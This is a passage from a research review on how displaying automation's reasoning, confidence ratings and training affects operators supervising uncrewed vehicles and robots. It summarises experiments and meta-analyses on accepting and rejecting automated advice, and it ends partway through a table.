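Someone who supervises several vehicles at once has little time to steer any of them, so much of the job is judging plans. Software proposes which vehicle to send or which way to send it, and the operator accepts the proposal or chooses something else. Researchers have simulated this job many times, notably at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Western Australia. They deliberately make some recommendations wrong and vary how much of the software's reasoning the operator sees, usually following the three levels of the SAT model. They can then measure separately how often operators accept good advice and reject bad advice.

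### One recommendation on two displays

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) used a typical version of the task. On each mission, people chose one of two vehicles to send to a search area. The vehicles differed on three capabilities: how long they would take, how easily others could discover them and how much fuel they would use. Lower figures were better, and hazards on a vehicle's path changed its figures. Each capability had a weight that changed from mission to mission. The better vehicle was the one with better figures on the capabilities that together carried more weight.

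Suppose the choice is between a ground vehicle and a drone, and a thunderstorm on the drone's path will add 14 minutes to its journey. (The numbers are made up for illustration.)

| Capability | Weight | Ground vehicle | Drone, ignoring the storm | Drone, with the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to destination | 45% | 40 | 30 | 44 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Fuel | 10% | 60 | 45 | 45 |

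The ground vehicle is the right choice because it is better on time and discoverability, which together carry 90% of the weight. But if the software misses the storm, it calculates that the drone is better on time and fuel, which together carry 55%, and recommends the drone.

With low transparency, the operator sees the drone labelled "Plan A" and the ground vehicle labelled "Plan B". A table shows the weight of each capability, with taller rows for the more important ones. The map shows each vehicle's original figures and a symbol for the storm with its effect. The operator has all the information needed to find the mistake, but has to do the calculations.

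With high transparency, the table also marks which vehicle the software rates better on each capability, and a graph shows how it calculated each score. A hazard symbol and a number appear above a bar if the software has adjusted that score. In the example, the bar for the drone's journey shows 30 minutes with no storm symbol above it. An operator can see what the software missed by comparing the graph with the map, but the graph alone presents a consistent case for the drone, with its winning bars outlined in green.

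Spotting an error isn't always a reason to reject the plan. If the storm added only five minutes, the drone would still be faster and the recommendation would still be right. The researchers put such harmless errors into 10% of the missions with correct advice, so people couldn't succeed by choosing Plan B whenever something looked wrong.

### Watching a squad's robot

Some of the Army's early work tested whether people understood a robot, without asking them to judge its advice. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 college students watch an icon of a small ground vehicle travelling with soldiers along a set route. The first group of 15 saw only the vehicle's current status, shown as four coloured icons for its battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications. The second group also saw zones on the map that could help or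 harm the vehicle, such as rough ground or places under shelling, which explained why its status changed. The third group saw all of this plus the vehicle's predicted status at the end of the route, and fainter colours for uncertain zones.

| Display | Correct answers | Trust before | Trust after | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 78% | 54.6 | 52.7 | 38 |
| Status and reasons | 78% | 57.2 | 60.7 | 37 |
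| Status, reasons and projections | 76% | 61.5 | 60.1 | 41 |

Boyce and colleagues compared correct answers to four situation-awareness questions across all three groups and found no reliable difference between any two groups on any question. They left out a question about why the vehicle's resources had fallen because people who saw only the status had no hazards on their screen. That group scored 31% on it, against 86% and 79% in the other groups. Seeing the zones clearly helped people know about them but didn't help them keep track of anything else, and the projections added nothing measurable.

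Trust rose only among people who saw reasons without projections, and this result is fragile. The difference between the groups in how trust changed was barely significant (p = 0.045), no two groups differed reliably, and there was no such effect on another trust questionnaire. The groups also started with different levels of trust, and the two that saw more information ended with almost the same level. The researchers said the experiment was better treated as a pilot because the groups were so small.

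The study's most useful finding may be that people given the most information seem to have fallen back on the simplest part of it. When asked which parts of the display they had found useful, 12 of the 15 people with the fullest display named the current-status icons. Only three named the zones, and nobody named the projections or the uncertainty. People who saw the zones without the projections mostly named the zones.

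*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (2016) later compared four displays for the same simulated robot and reached a different result. People trusted the robot most and had the best situation awareness when it gave predictions as well as plans and reasons. Workload again didn't differ. Predictions can therefore help, but that may depend on how the designer draws them. People didn't have to decide whether to follow the robot in either experiment, so higher trust can't be counted as a success.

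### Judging plans that may be wrong

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software offered a preferred plan and a backup, and participants chose between them. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

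When people saw more of the reasoning, they used the advice more accurately and trusted the software more, without taking longer or reporting more workload. Stowers and colleagues (2020) obtained similar results in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. Both experiments included statements about uncertainty in the surroundings, such as a warning that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, adding such statements to a full explanation can make people more likely to accept correct advice. A statement about fog is more specific than an overall confidence score and gives the operator something to look into.

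In the Army's convoy experiments, showing people more of the agent's reasoning did not always help. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which people guided a convoy of three vehicles with RoboLeader, a route planner that suggested detours around possible threats and was sometimes wrong. In an experiment where people had little other information about their surroundings, they were less inclined to accept bad suggestions when RoboLeader gave its reasons, but more inclined again when it also stated the age of the underlying report. Operators still have to work out how much a report's age matters, so this detail may have made the reasons harder to use, as the overload account predicts, although it was only a few words long.

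Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) ran another experiment on choosing vehicles. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that greater transparency made people more biased towards the software's advice, less likely to reject it when it was wrong, and worse overall at telling good advice from bad.

### Accepting more good advice

The 2024 Australian experiment had enough people and missions to measure both kinds of mistake fairly precisely. Its 131 students each completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high, with up to 25 seconds for each. The software was wrong on a quarter of the missions. These are the averages from Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, with the share of correct decisions calculated from the first two rows.

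| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

High transparency improved nearly every measure without adding time. But almost all of the four extra correct decisions per 100 missions came from accepting good advice. People still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, even though the graph showed them the software's mistake.

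This result fits neither the competence-signal account, which predicts that people accept more bad advice, nor the SAT model, which predicts that they accept less. The graph may explain the mixed result. It usually agrees with the map when the advice is right, so an operator who was unsure of the sums can accept the plan with more confidence. But the graph still supports the advice when it is wrong, and the only sign of trouble is a missing symbol or an incorrect number that the operator has to look for.

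In 20 practice missions without the software, the same students chose correctly 82–84% of the time and took about 14 seconds. The low-transparency advice therefore saved them time but doesn't seem to have improved their choices, and the fuller display added only a few percentage points of accuracy. Practice always came first, though, so the students' unaided accuracy would probably have improved with more experience.

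### When the software rates its own confidence

Half the participants in this experiment also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They learned during training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and these figures were accurate. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, time, workload or trust.

People did use the software's confidence ratings. When the rating was moderate rather than high, they took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice (74% against 64%), but they also accepted less of the right advice (87% against 91%), so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

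Confidence scores had seemed very useful in Wang, Pynadath and Hill's experiments with a robot scout. The difference is probably that people could respond to a low score from the scout by putting on protective gear, which had little downside, whereas operators choosing between two vehicles had no such cautious option. A recommendation that is 60% likely to be right is still a better bet than the alternative, so the label alone never justified choosing Plan B. Operators could only use it to decide when to check more carefully, and the fuller display didn't help them any more on low-confidence missions than on others.

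Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point to an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which confidence information did reduce over-reliance among pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so simply rejecting it was a good strategy, and some of the pilots reported doing so.

The labels also carry a risk, because people most often missed the software's errors when it was highly confident. It was wrong on 10 of the 100 high-confidence missions. A lack of vital information may make a vehicle both highly confident and wrong.

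### When the software is wrong more or less often

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied how often the software made mistakes. They divided 193 people into four groups, each with software that was either 65% or 90% reliable and a display that showed either only the software's final scores or also how it had calculated them. Everybody completed 120 missions. They had to choose a vehicle and state whether the software's information was accurate, so accepting correct advice blindly was not enough to succeed.

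People handled correct recommendations less well when the software was unreliable if the display showed only the final scores, but about equally well at either level of reliability if it also showed the calculations. Overall, they handled 94% of correct recommendations properly with the calculations and 88% without them. With the calculations, they also decided faster (13.5 seconds against 18.0) and reported slightly less workload (53 against 58 out of 100). Showing how the software reached its scores therefore reduced under-reliance on a system that was often wrong but still worth consulting.

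Seeing the software's calculations didn't protect people from over-relying on the more reliable version. Among people who saw the calculations, those with 65% reliable software rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations, while those with 90% reliable software rejected 65%. People who saw only the final scores from the 90% reliable software rejected 67%.

The evidence for this drop is weaker than the evidence on correct recommendations. Neither reliability nor the display had a significant overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice, and the effect of reliability didn't differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.12). The more reliable software also gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions per person, and some of those recommendations were still correct, so each person had few chances to reject a bad one. Still, theories of monitoring predict this drop, because checking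 software that is nearly always right rarely reveals an error.

People trusted the more reliable software more, rating it 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the less reliable software. The fuller display made no difference to trust, although it had improved people's decisions. Trust seems well calibrated to reliability, but people had ways to judge the software besides the display. The instructions described it as either "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable", and participants learned after every mission whether it had been right.

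Gegoff and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that had varied both reliability and transparency. In one, a simulation of a drone swarm, transparency improved people's use of the advice by a similar amount whether the software was 70% or 90% reliable. In the other, which used the Army's squad robot, reliability affected trust but transparency had no measurable effect. The finding that explanations help most when software is unreliable therefore still needs to be replicated.

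### Raising the stakes

If people overlook errors because checking doesn't seem worth the effort, they should catch more when mistakes cost them more money. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) tested this by telling participants that mistakes on high-risk missions would cost them more of their bonus payment. On those missions, participants checked the advice more often and rejected more of it when it was wrong. This suggests that people can find the errors when they have a reason to check.

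Two years later, the first of two experiments in Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, did not reproduce the effect. Its 73 participants completed a similar task with the same kind of bonus, but they were no more accurate on high-risk missions and spent no longer on them. A few dollars are a poor substitute for a damaged vehicle or an injured person, so neither result shows how much operators would change their checking if the danger were real.

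### Letting operators choose how much to see

Tatasciore and colleagues ran the 2025 experiments mainly to test whether operators would do better if they could choose the level of transparency. They reasoned that people who ask for an explanation are more likely to read it properly. In both experiments, the software was right on 80% of missions, and participants completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 in which they chose the level.

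In the first experiment, people previewed each mission for six seconds and then chose a display. They chose the fuller one only 39% of the time, although there was no penalty for doing so. Twelve of the 73 participants never chose it and four always did. People chose it for missions they rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the others), but whether a mission was high-risk made no reliable difference to their choice.

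Participants accepted 88% of the correct advice with low transparency, 92% with high transparency and 91% when they chose the level themselves. They didn't reject significantly more wrong advice in any of these conditions, and their overall ability to tell right from wrong advice didn't change. They reported a higher workload in the block where they had to choose.

The researchers suspected that the preview had given people a head start on every mission, and that mixing the low- and high-transparency missions at random had stopped them from developing a routine. In the second experiment, 88 new participants had no preview and used each display in a separate block. When they could choose, they started with the low-transparency display and could click to add the rest of the information. They did so on 43% of missions, and 21 people never did. Again, choosing did not make people more accurate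 than having either display throughout.

These averages can't show whether the explanations helped when people asked for them. People asked on the missions they found difficult, where they would have made more mistakes anyway. They may also have misjudged when they needed help. The storm in the earlier example is dangerous because the recommendation looks reasonable without it, so a hurried operator may never realize they should ask for an explanation.

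An earlier experiment described by Tatasciore and colleagues better supports letting operators choose. People who could request information as they needed it did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, with similar accuracy and more trust. Hiding detail until operators ask for it may therefore save time, even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

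The new experiments also failed to repeat the team's main finding, because high transparency didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong compared with low transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore combined the results of six of their own experiments, including these two. On average, high transparency made people more accurate, faster and more trusting, and lowered their workload. They were more accurate because they accepted correct advice more often. They also became more biased towards agreeing with the software, and didn't reject wrong advice any more often.

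### Taking the recommendation away

If operators tend to favour what the software recommends, perhaps it should show its calculations and let them choose. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. Each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. A third of the students had no extra information, a third saw the software's final scores, and a third saw the scores and how it calculated them.

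People chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. Without a recommendation, people who had the graphs did no better than people who had only the map, and they reported a higher workload.

Operators did seem to examine the graphs more closely when the software didn't recommend a vehicle. They correctly judged whether the information was accurate on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to make up for losing the recommendation. Removing recommendations to make operators think harder therefore doesn't look worthwhile, at least when the software is right more than 80% of the time.

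This experiment also helps explain why more information can make people faster. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 with final scores and 15.7 with scores and calculations. To check a final score, people had to redo the sum themselves. With the calculation on the screen, they could match each hazard on the map to a symbol on the graph. A partial explanation can therefore be the slowest to use, because it gives the operator something to verify but no quick way to verify it. The groups with graphs also had to judge whether the information was accurate, which may account for some of their extra time compared with the group without graphs.

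### More vehicles and less time

These participants all saw one decision at a time, in a fixed layout made mostly of simple symbols. Other displays have been less successful. In a report for the US Army, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) found that transparent displays raised workload and made people worse at monitoring their systems.

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied displays for people who oversee several mostly autonomous drones, running user studies with beginners and experienced drone operators. Detailed explanations helped to account for what each drone was doing, but could overload people and weaken their grasp of the whole situation. This problem is likely to grow with the number of vehicles. An operator with six drones may need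 to know why one has turned back, but could miss that explanation if all six appear at once. Designers have to decide which drone's reasons to show and when, a problem that doesn't arise when the screen contains a single recommendation.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested transparency with 34 professional ship navigators. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count this among the studies in which experts generally did better with transparent systems, but they also draw a warning from it about decisions that must be made quickly. A navigator on a collision course can't spend long on the software's reasons.

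Two of the Australian team's earlier experiments are consistent with this caution. People were less accurate when they had a second task or less time to decide, and transparency didn't reduce that loss of accuracy.

### From short missions to long shifts

The simulations differ most from real supervision in how often errors occur. In the 2024 experiment, each person made 200 decisions in a two-hour session, and 50 of the recommendations were wrong. Each decision took about 11 seconds, so a wrong recommendation came up about once every 45 seconds of decision time, whereas the operator of a mature autonomous vehicle might wait hours for one.

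When errors are rarer, operators must check more explanations to find each one. If comparing an explanation with the map takes five seconds, an operator spends 20 seconds checking per error when one recommendation in four is wrong, and about 83 minutes when one in a thousand is wrong. Gegoff and colleagues reported that rejections fell from 76% to 65% when the software's reliability rose from 65% to 90%, which is still far less reliable than anyone would want a driverless car to be. Their result can't simply be extrapolated to rarer errors, but it gives no reason to expect that people would read explanations more carefully as errors became rarer.

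Participants in the experiments also knew when to pay attention, because a recommendation appeared, a clock started, and they had to press a button. An operator monitoring a vehicle that carries on by default has to notice a problem before deciding what to do, and an explanation can't help if the operator is looking elsewhere. Participants also learned after every mission whether the software had been right, so they could keep adjusting how much they relied on it. On a real shift, an operator who accepts a slightly worse route may never find out that it was worse.

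Boyce and colleagues' experiment came closest to passive watching, but even there the vehicle stopped regularly so that people could answer questions. The session lasted about two hours, and the researchers installed a camera in the room in case anyone started to fall asleep.

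## Reviews and meta-analyses of transparency

The experiments on supervising uninhabited vehicles have produced conflicting results about how much of the software's reasoning an operator should see. Many were small, so some of the conflict may be due to chance. Looking at the studies together can help. Researchers have done this through systematic reviews, in which they search the literature by a fixed procedure and describe what the studies found, and meta-analyses, in which they also combine the results into a single number.

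### Two systematic reviews

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. The review is part of van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. They searched broadly and followed PRISMA, a standard method for selecting and reporting studies. Participants in the experiments responded to a system's proposals, supervised the system or only monitored it.

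When people responded to proposals or supervised, transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload. This conclusion does not cover people who only monitored, which is what the operator of a self-driving vehicle does most of the time. Results also varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

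*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reviewed five studies in detail, each comparing three or four levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only a plan or basic status, and the next added the software's reasoning. The studies differed in what they added at higher levels.

| Task | Added after the reasoning | Effect of the addition |
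|---|---|---|
| Choosing vehicle plans (Mercado and colleagues) | Uncertainty | Correct advice accepted 89% of the time, against 87% |
| Choosing vehicle plans (Stowers and colleagues) | Projected outcomes, then uncertainty | Most correct advice accepted with everything shown, but uncertainty lowered usability ratings |
| Monitoring a squad's robot | Predicted outcomes, then uncertainty | Situation awareness better with predictions, but not once uncertainty was added |
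| Choosing a route for soldiers on foot | Predicted use of resources | Worse performance |
| Choosing a route for a convoy | Age of the report | No change in correct decisions, but worse performance on another measure |

The highest level of transparency did not always produce the best result. But "high transparency" meant a statement of uncertainty in one study, a forecast in another and the age of a report in a third, so the studies can't show how many levels are ideal. They do suggest that explaining the system's reasoning provides most of the benefit. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, this explanation raised acceptance of correct advice by 11 percentage points, and information about uncertainty added only 2 more.

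Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm operators. The studies offer little direct support for this, because those that measured workload and response times found no clear effect of transparency on either. The extra information may instead have been hard to interpret, like the age of a report in the convoy experiment.

Short (2026) reports in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* that more transparency did not always improve accuracy in the literature, but no study found that it significantly reduced accuracy. Bhaskara, however, counts two studies in which additional information made performance worse. Both findings may be true if performance fell on measures other than accuracy.

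### The meta-analysis that found large benefits

A meta-analysis averages results across studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. A reviewer who only describes results can easily give an experiment with 15 people as much weight as one with 200. The results are averaged as effect sizes, which express the difference between two conditions in standard deviations so that results measured on different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Each average has a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true average in 95% of repetitions. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no average effect.

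Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, pooled the effects of introducing transparency or increasing it. Short's thesis, which Wickens co-advised, gives these averages:

| Outcome | Overall | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
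| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The drop in errors is large. If error rates follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.99 means that the average person with more transparency made fewer errors than about 84% of people with less. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), Sargent and colleagues also found a medium-sized gain in speed and better situation awareness.

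The benefit was less than half as large when the automation failed, which is when an operator's judgement matters most. The overall figure for errors is very close to the figure for routine work. If it is a weighted average of the figures for routine work and failures, routine work supplied about 95% of the weight, so the overall figure is weak evidence about the benefit during failures.

When the automation was more transparent, people also depended on it much more during failures. That could be harmful if they were following wrong advice, but they made fewer errors, so "dependence" may include sensible use of the parts that still worked. The averages can't distinguish sensible use from following wrong advice.

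Transparency raised trust nearly twice as much as dependence. Pharmer and colleagues describe a similar gap in a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, in which making automation more reliable affected trust over twice as much as dependence. In that analysis, people who trusted automation more than others did were not reliably more dependent on it. Pooled trust ratings therefore can't be used as a measure of pooled behaviour.

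### The meta-analysis that could not confirm a benefit

Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a less encouraging result in a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*. In a talk that year, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi described how the studies were chosen from 660 articles and another 629 from reference lists. To qualify, an experiment had to assign people to conditions at random, involve some uncertainty and vulnerability, and vary what the automation disclosed about itself. Forty-six experiments qualified, and 30 of them measured task performance.

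Rajabiyazdi was concerned about comparing dissimilar experiments and grouped them by how many types of information they added. One comparison covered experiments that added a single type, such as the automation's status, and kept the rest of the display the same. Other comparisons covered experiments that added two types, or more than two.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* covers ten studies of how transparency affects task performance. It concludes that they do not show that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies. This does not establish that transparency has no effect.

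Suppose ten experiments have 40 people each, and half the people in each experiment get the extra information. The average effect is 0.3, and the true effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each experiment has a sampling variance of about 4/40 = 0.1, so the standard error of the average is √((0.5² + 0.1)/10) ≈ 0.19. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.3 ± 0.37, or −0.07 to 0.67. A researcher couldn't conclude that transparency helps on average, but couldn't rule out a fairly large benefit either.

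A designer also wants to know the effect in the next system, which may differ from the average. Rajabiyazdi therefore recommends a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true effect in a new setting. In the example it runs from about −0.9 to 1.5, so the same kind of display might do serious harm in one control room and a lot of good in another.

Rajabiyazdi also grouped the ten studies by the number of tasks people had to do and the skill they needed, to try to find out where transparency helps. But eight studies fell into one skill group and the other two groups had one study each, too few to compare.

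### Why the two disagree

| | Sargent and colleagues | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 81, by Rajabiyazdi's count | 46 eligible experiments, 10 in the published example |
| What counted as transparency | Information that helps people understand what the automation is doing and why, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions | Disclosure of information about the automation |
| Comparison | Any introduction of or increase in transparency | One type of information added |
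| Outcomes pooled | Errors, speed, trust, dependence, situation awareness | Task performance |
| Result | Large reduction in errors | No reliable average improvement |

The most obvious explanation is that Rajabiyazdi's analysis included only ten studies, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result. Under the assumptions of the made-up example, an average benefit of 0.99 would have had a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 1.4, well above zero. An effect that large could have gone undetected only if results varied enormously between studies. It is more likely that the average benefit in these studies was smaller.

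The type of comparison could explain a smaller benefit. Adding reasons to a bare plan and adding uncertainty to a display that already gives reasons both count as adding one type of information. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the gains from these two steps were 11 and 2 percentage points. An average that mixes first and later additions will be lower than one that compares bare displays with full ones. How much this matters depends on how many of the ten studies tested later additions.

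The outcome measures differ too. Sargent and colleagues analyzed errors and speed separately, whereas Rajabiyazdi pooled measures of task performance. If a display made people more accurate in some studies but slower in others, pooling them would hide part of the gain in accuracy.

Weak or selectively published studies could also have inflated the larger result. Rajabiyazdi's stricter inclusion criteria may have removed some of these studies, but the analysis presented in the 2023 talk had not yet been checked for publication bias or study quality. Incomplete reporting also kept some results out of the analysis, and nobody knows whether those results were better or worse than the rest.

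The published material does not show which of these differences matters most. Finding out would require running both kinds of comparison on the same studies, and neither team appears to have done so. The type of comparison seems the best candidate, because it predicts the direction of the disagreement and Bhaskara's review contains an example of it. Rajabiyazdi's broader conclusion, that there is little evidence for transparency as a general design principle, is a fair warning to designers who expect it to work everywhere, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that particular kinds of information help with particular tasks.

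### Different meanings of transparency

Researchers do not agree on what transparency is. Under the definition in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), the interface should let people directly observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects. Bhaskara defines transparency as the operator's awareness of what the system is doing and intends to do. Another definition, quoted in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, is "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system".

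The definition of transparency affects what an experiment can show. If a display confuses people, its failure is evidence against transparency when transparency means information on a screen, but not when it means understanding, because then the display was never transparent. A meta-analysis needs a definition based on what is displayed, because otherwise researchers could exclude any display that didn't work.

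Even with that definition, "transparency" covers very different interventions. Pharmer and colleagues tested two of them with a simulated ship and a decision aid that recommended which way to turn to avoid a collision. In one experiment, 72 students read beforehand which factors the aid used. They followed its advice more often and steered more safely than people in an earlier experiment, who followed it 71% of the time although it was right 87% of the time. In the other experiment, half the participants saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation, but this brought no benefit.

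Other changes besides the instructions may have contributed to the gain in the first experiment. Pharmer and colleagues had also changed the aid to account for the rules of navigation, and they had taught those rules to everyone. The aid's advice may have seemed more sensible because it broke the rules less often. A meta-analysis that counts this experiment as a success for transparency might be attributing the effect of a better algorithm to an explanation.

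The reliability of the automation may also change the effect of transparency. In two experiments by Short, with 208 and 163 people, participants decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow. The forecasts were 70% or 90% reliable, and some participants also saw the raw data. Seeing the data tended to help most when the forecasts were less reliable, as in Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle experiment. But two of the earlier experiments that Short describes showed no such interaction, and another, with a simulated coffee factory, showed that fuller information widened the gap in trust between reliable and unreliable automation. Two meta-analyses could therefore reach different averages partly because one included more unreliable systems.

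### Newer pooled results

No meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover explanation displays for robot operators in general. The largest recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers AI advice. In one pooled comparison, with 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who worked without AI. In another, with 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly. Much of the benefit over working without AI may therefore come from the advice rather than the explanations.

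Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. If the same is true of research on vehicles and control rooms, the large effects that Sargent and colleagues found may be overestimates. In Haag's analysis, the type of explanation did not significantly change the effect on performance, which is some evidence that differences in content don't explain conflicting results. But Haag compared ways of explaining an AI's output, a narrower range than the raw data, confidence ratings and instructions that Sargent and colleagues combined.

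*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies and finds a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This fits the SAT model's prediction that better-informed operators will perform better. But the association can't show that better awareness improves performance, since skilled operators may be better at both.

The pooled analysis closest to robot supervision is Tatasciore and colleagues' analysis of their own vehicle experiments, in which accuracy improved only because people accepted more correct advice. It avoids most of the problems with definitions because the task and the two displays were the same or very similar throughout. It also includes the team's two disappointing 2025 experiments, which reduces the risk of selective publication. When the researchers planned the first of those, they expected from their previous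 work an effect of 0.43 on how accurately people used the advice. That is less than half of Sargent and colleagues' effect on errors, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the 0.43 came from people who had used both displays.

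## Experiments on training operators

A display helps an operator only while it is on the screen, but training can leave the operator with a better mental model of the robot. Instructors can tell operators about a robot's limits, let them practise with it, or review a finished mission with them. An operator who has only heard about a fault may not recognise it when it happens. Operators who practise see what failures look like, but they learn nothing about failures that don't occur or that they don't notice. A review can reveal errors the operator missed, if the instructor noticed them or a recording captured them.

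### Telling people about a robot's limits

Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, found that people trusted an automated car less after it malfunctioned or handed control back to them, but their trust recovered as the car drove on without errors. Giving people clear information about the system beforehand prevented the drop. Steady trust is reasonable if the driver expected the fault, but a drop in trust might be safer after an unfamiliar one.

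In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested whether a warning also helps people deal with failures. Thirty teams photographed ground targets with a simulated drone. Two participants in each team worked as navigator and photographer. The participants believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room, following a script, who could fail on cue.

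Every team spent 30 minutes on slides and 40 minutes on a guided practice mission. Ten teams received only this standard training, and ten others received training meant to calibrate their trust. The second group's slides described the pilot as "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and encouraged them to be persistent with it. During their practice mission, the pilot replied late, and a researcher told them to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

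The remaining ten teams received coordination training, which encouraged them to share information but didn't warn them about the pilot. In their practice mission, the pilot set an example by passing on information early and asking for anything missing after 20 seconds instead of 60.

The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, and problems began after the first. The pilot misunderstood messages or flew at the wrong speed and height. In a simulated cyberattack, it headed for an enemy location while reporting that it was on course. Equipment also failed. For example, the photographer's screen lost its flight data.

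Participants rated the statement "I trusted the pilot" after the first and last missions. By the end, teams with the trust training agreed with it more than the other teams, because their trust had held steady. But they were no better than teams with standard training at overcoming the pilot's failures. The teams with coordination training were better at this and took their photographs more efficiently, although they trusted the pilot less than the teams that had received the warning.

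Johnson and colleagues conclude that the warning calibrated trust by lowering expectations, but their evidence is weak. They report a difference between the groups only after the last mission, but lower expectations should have produced one after the first. They found no significant effect on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill. They also didn't work out how much trust a pilot with these faults deserved, so the steady ratings may have been too high.

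Well-calibrated trust could make little difference in this task because only the pilot could steer the drone. A team that distrusted the pilot could keep sending messages or give up. A warning might be more useful to an operator who can take over. Even so, a habit of passing on information promptly helped these teams more than knowing that the pilot was unreliable. That habit didn't help with equipment failures, which teams could solve only by finding new routes for the information.

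Another approach is to teach people how a robot senses and plans. In *RHINO-AR*, Dengler, Graf and colleagues (2026) built a museum exhibit in which visitors wearing an augmented-reality headset choose a destination for a virtual robot, then see the path it plans and the floor it treats as passable. One mode darkens the room except for the surfaces that the robot's laser has hit, which shows that the robot can't see through or around obstacles.

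After using the exhibit, 22 visitors averaged 83% on four questions, and 12 of them answered everything correctly. Each question had two answer choices, so guessing would have given about 50%. One was about the robot's original use. Visitors didn't answer the questions beforehand, so the study doesn't show how much they learned from the exhibit.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes similar lessons for people who work with robots on missions. Instructors would survey how much each person trusts the robots, then explain the algorithms, logic and data behind the robots' decisions. Johnson and colleagues' results are a reason to test such a programme on performance as well as trust.

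### Practice and the feeling of understanding

Practice can correct a mistaken mental model or make people more confident in it. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) studied 31 nurses and nursing assistants while a robot patrolled their rehabilitation unit for five weeks. The robot entered patients' rooms and sent alerts to the staff's phones if it detected somebody on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. Staff could press a button in the app for a fuller explanation of an alert.

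The researchers asked six multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after a closed-door alert and how it detects a standing person. Staff also rated how sure they were of each answer. Nineteen people answered immediately before and after a hands-on tutorial.

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, topics covered | 13% | 42% |
| Confidence, topics covered (0–100) | 14 | 53 |
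| Correct answers, topics not covered | 24% | 30% |
| Confidence, topics not covered (0–100) | 16 | 41 |

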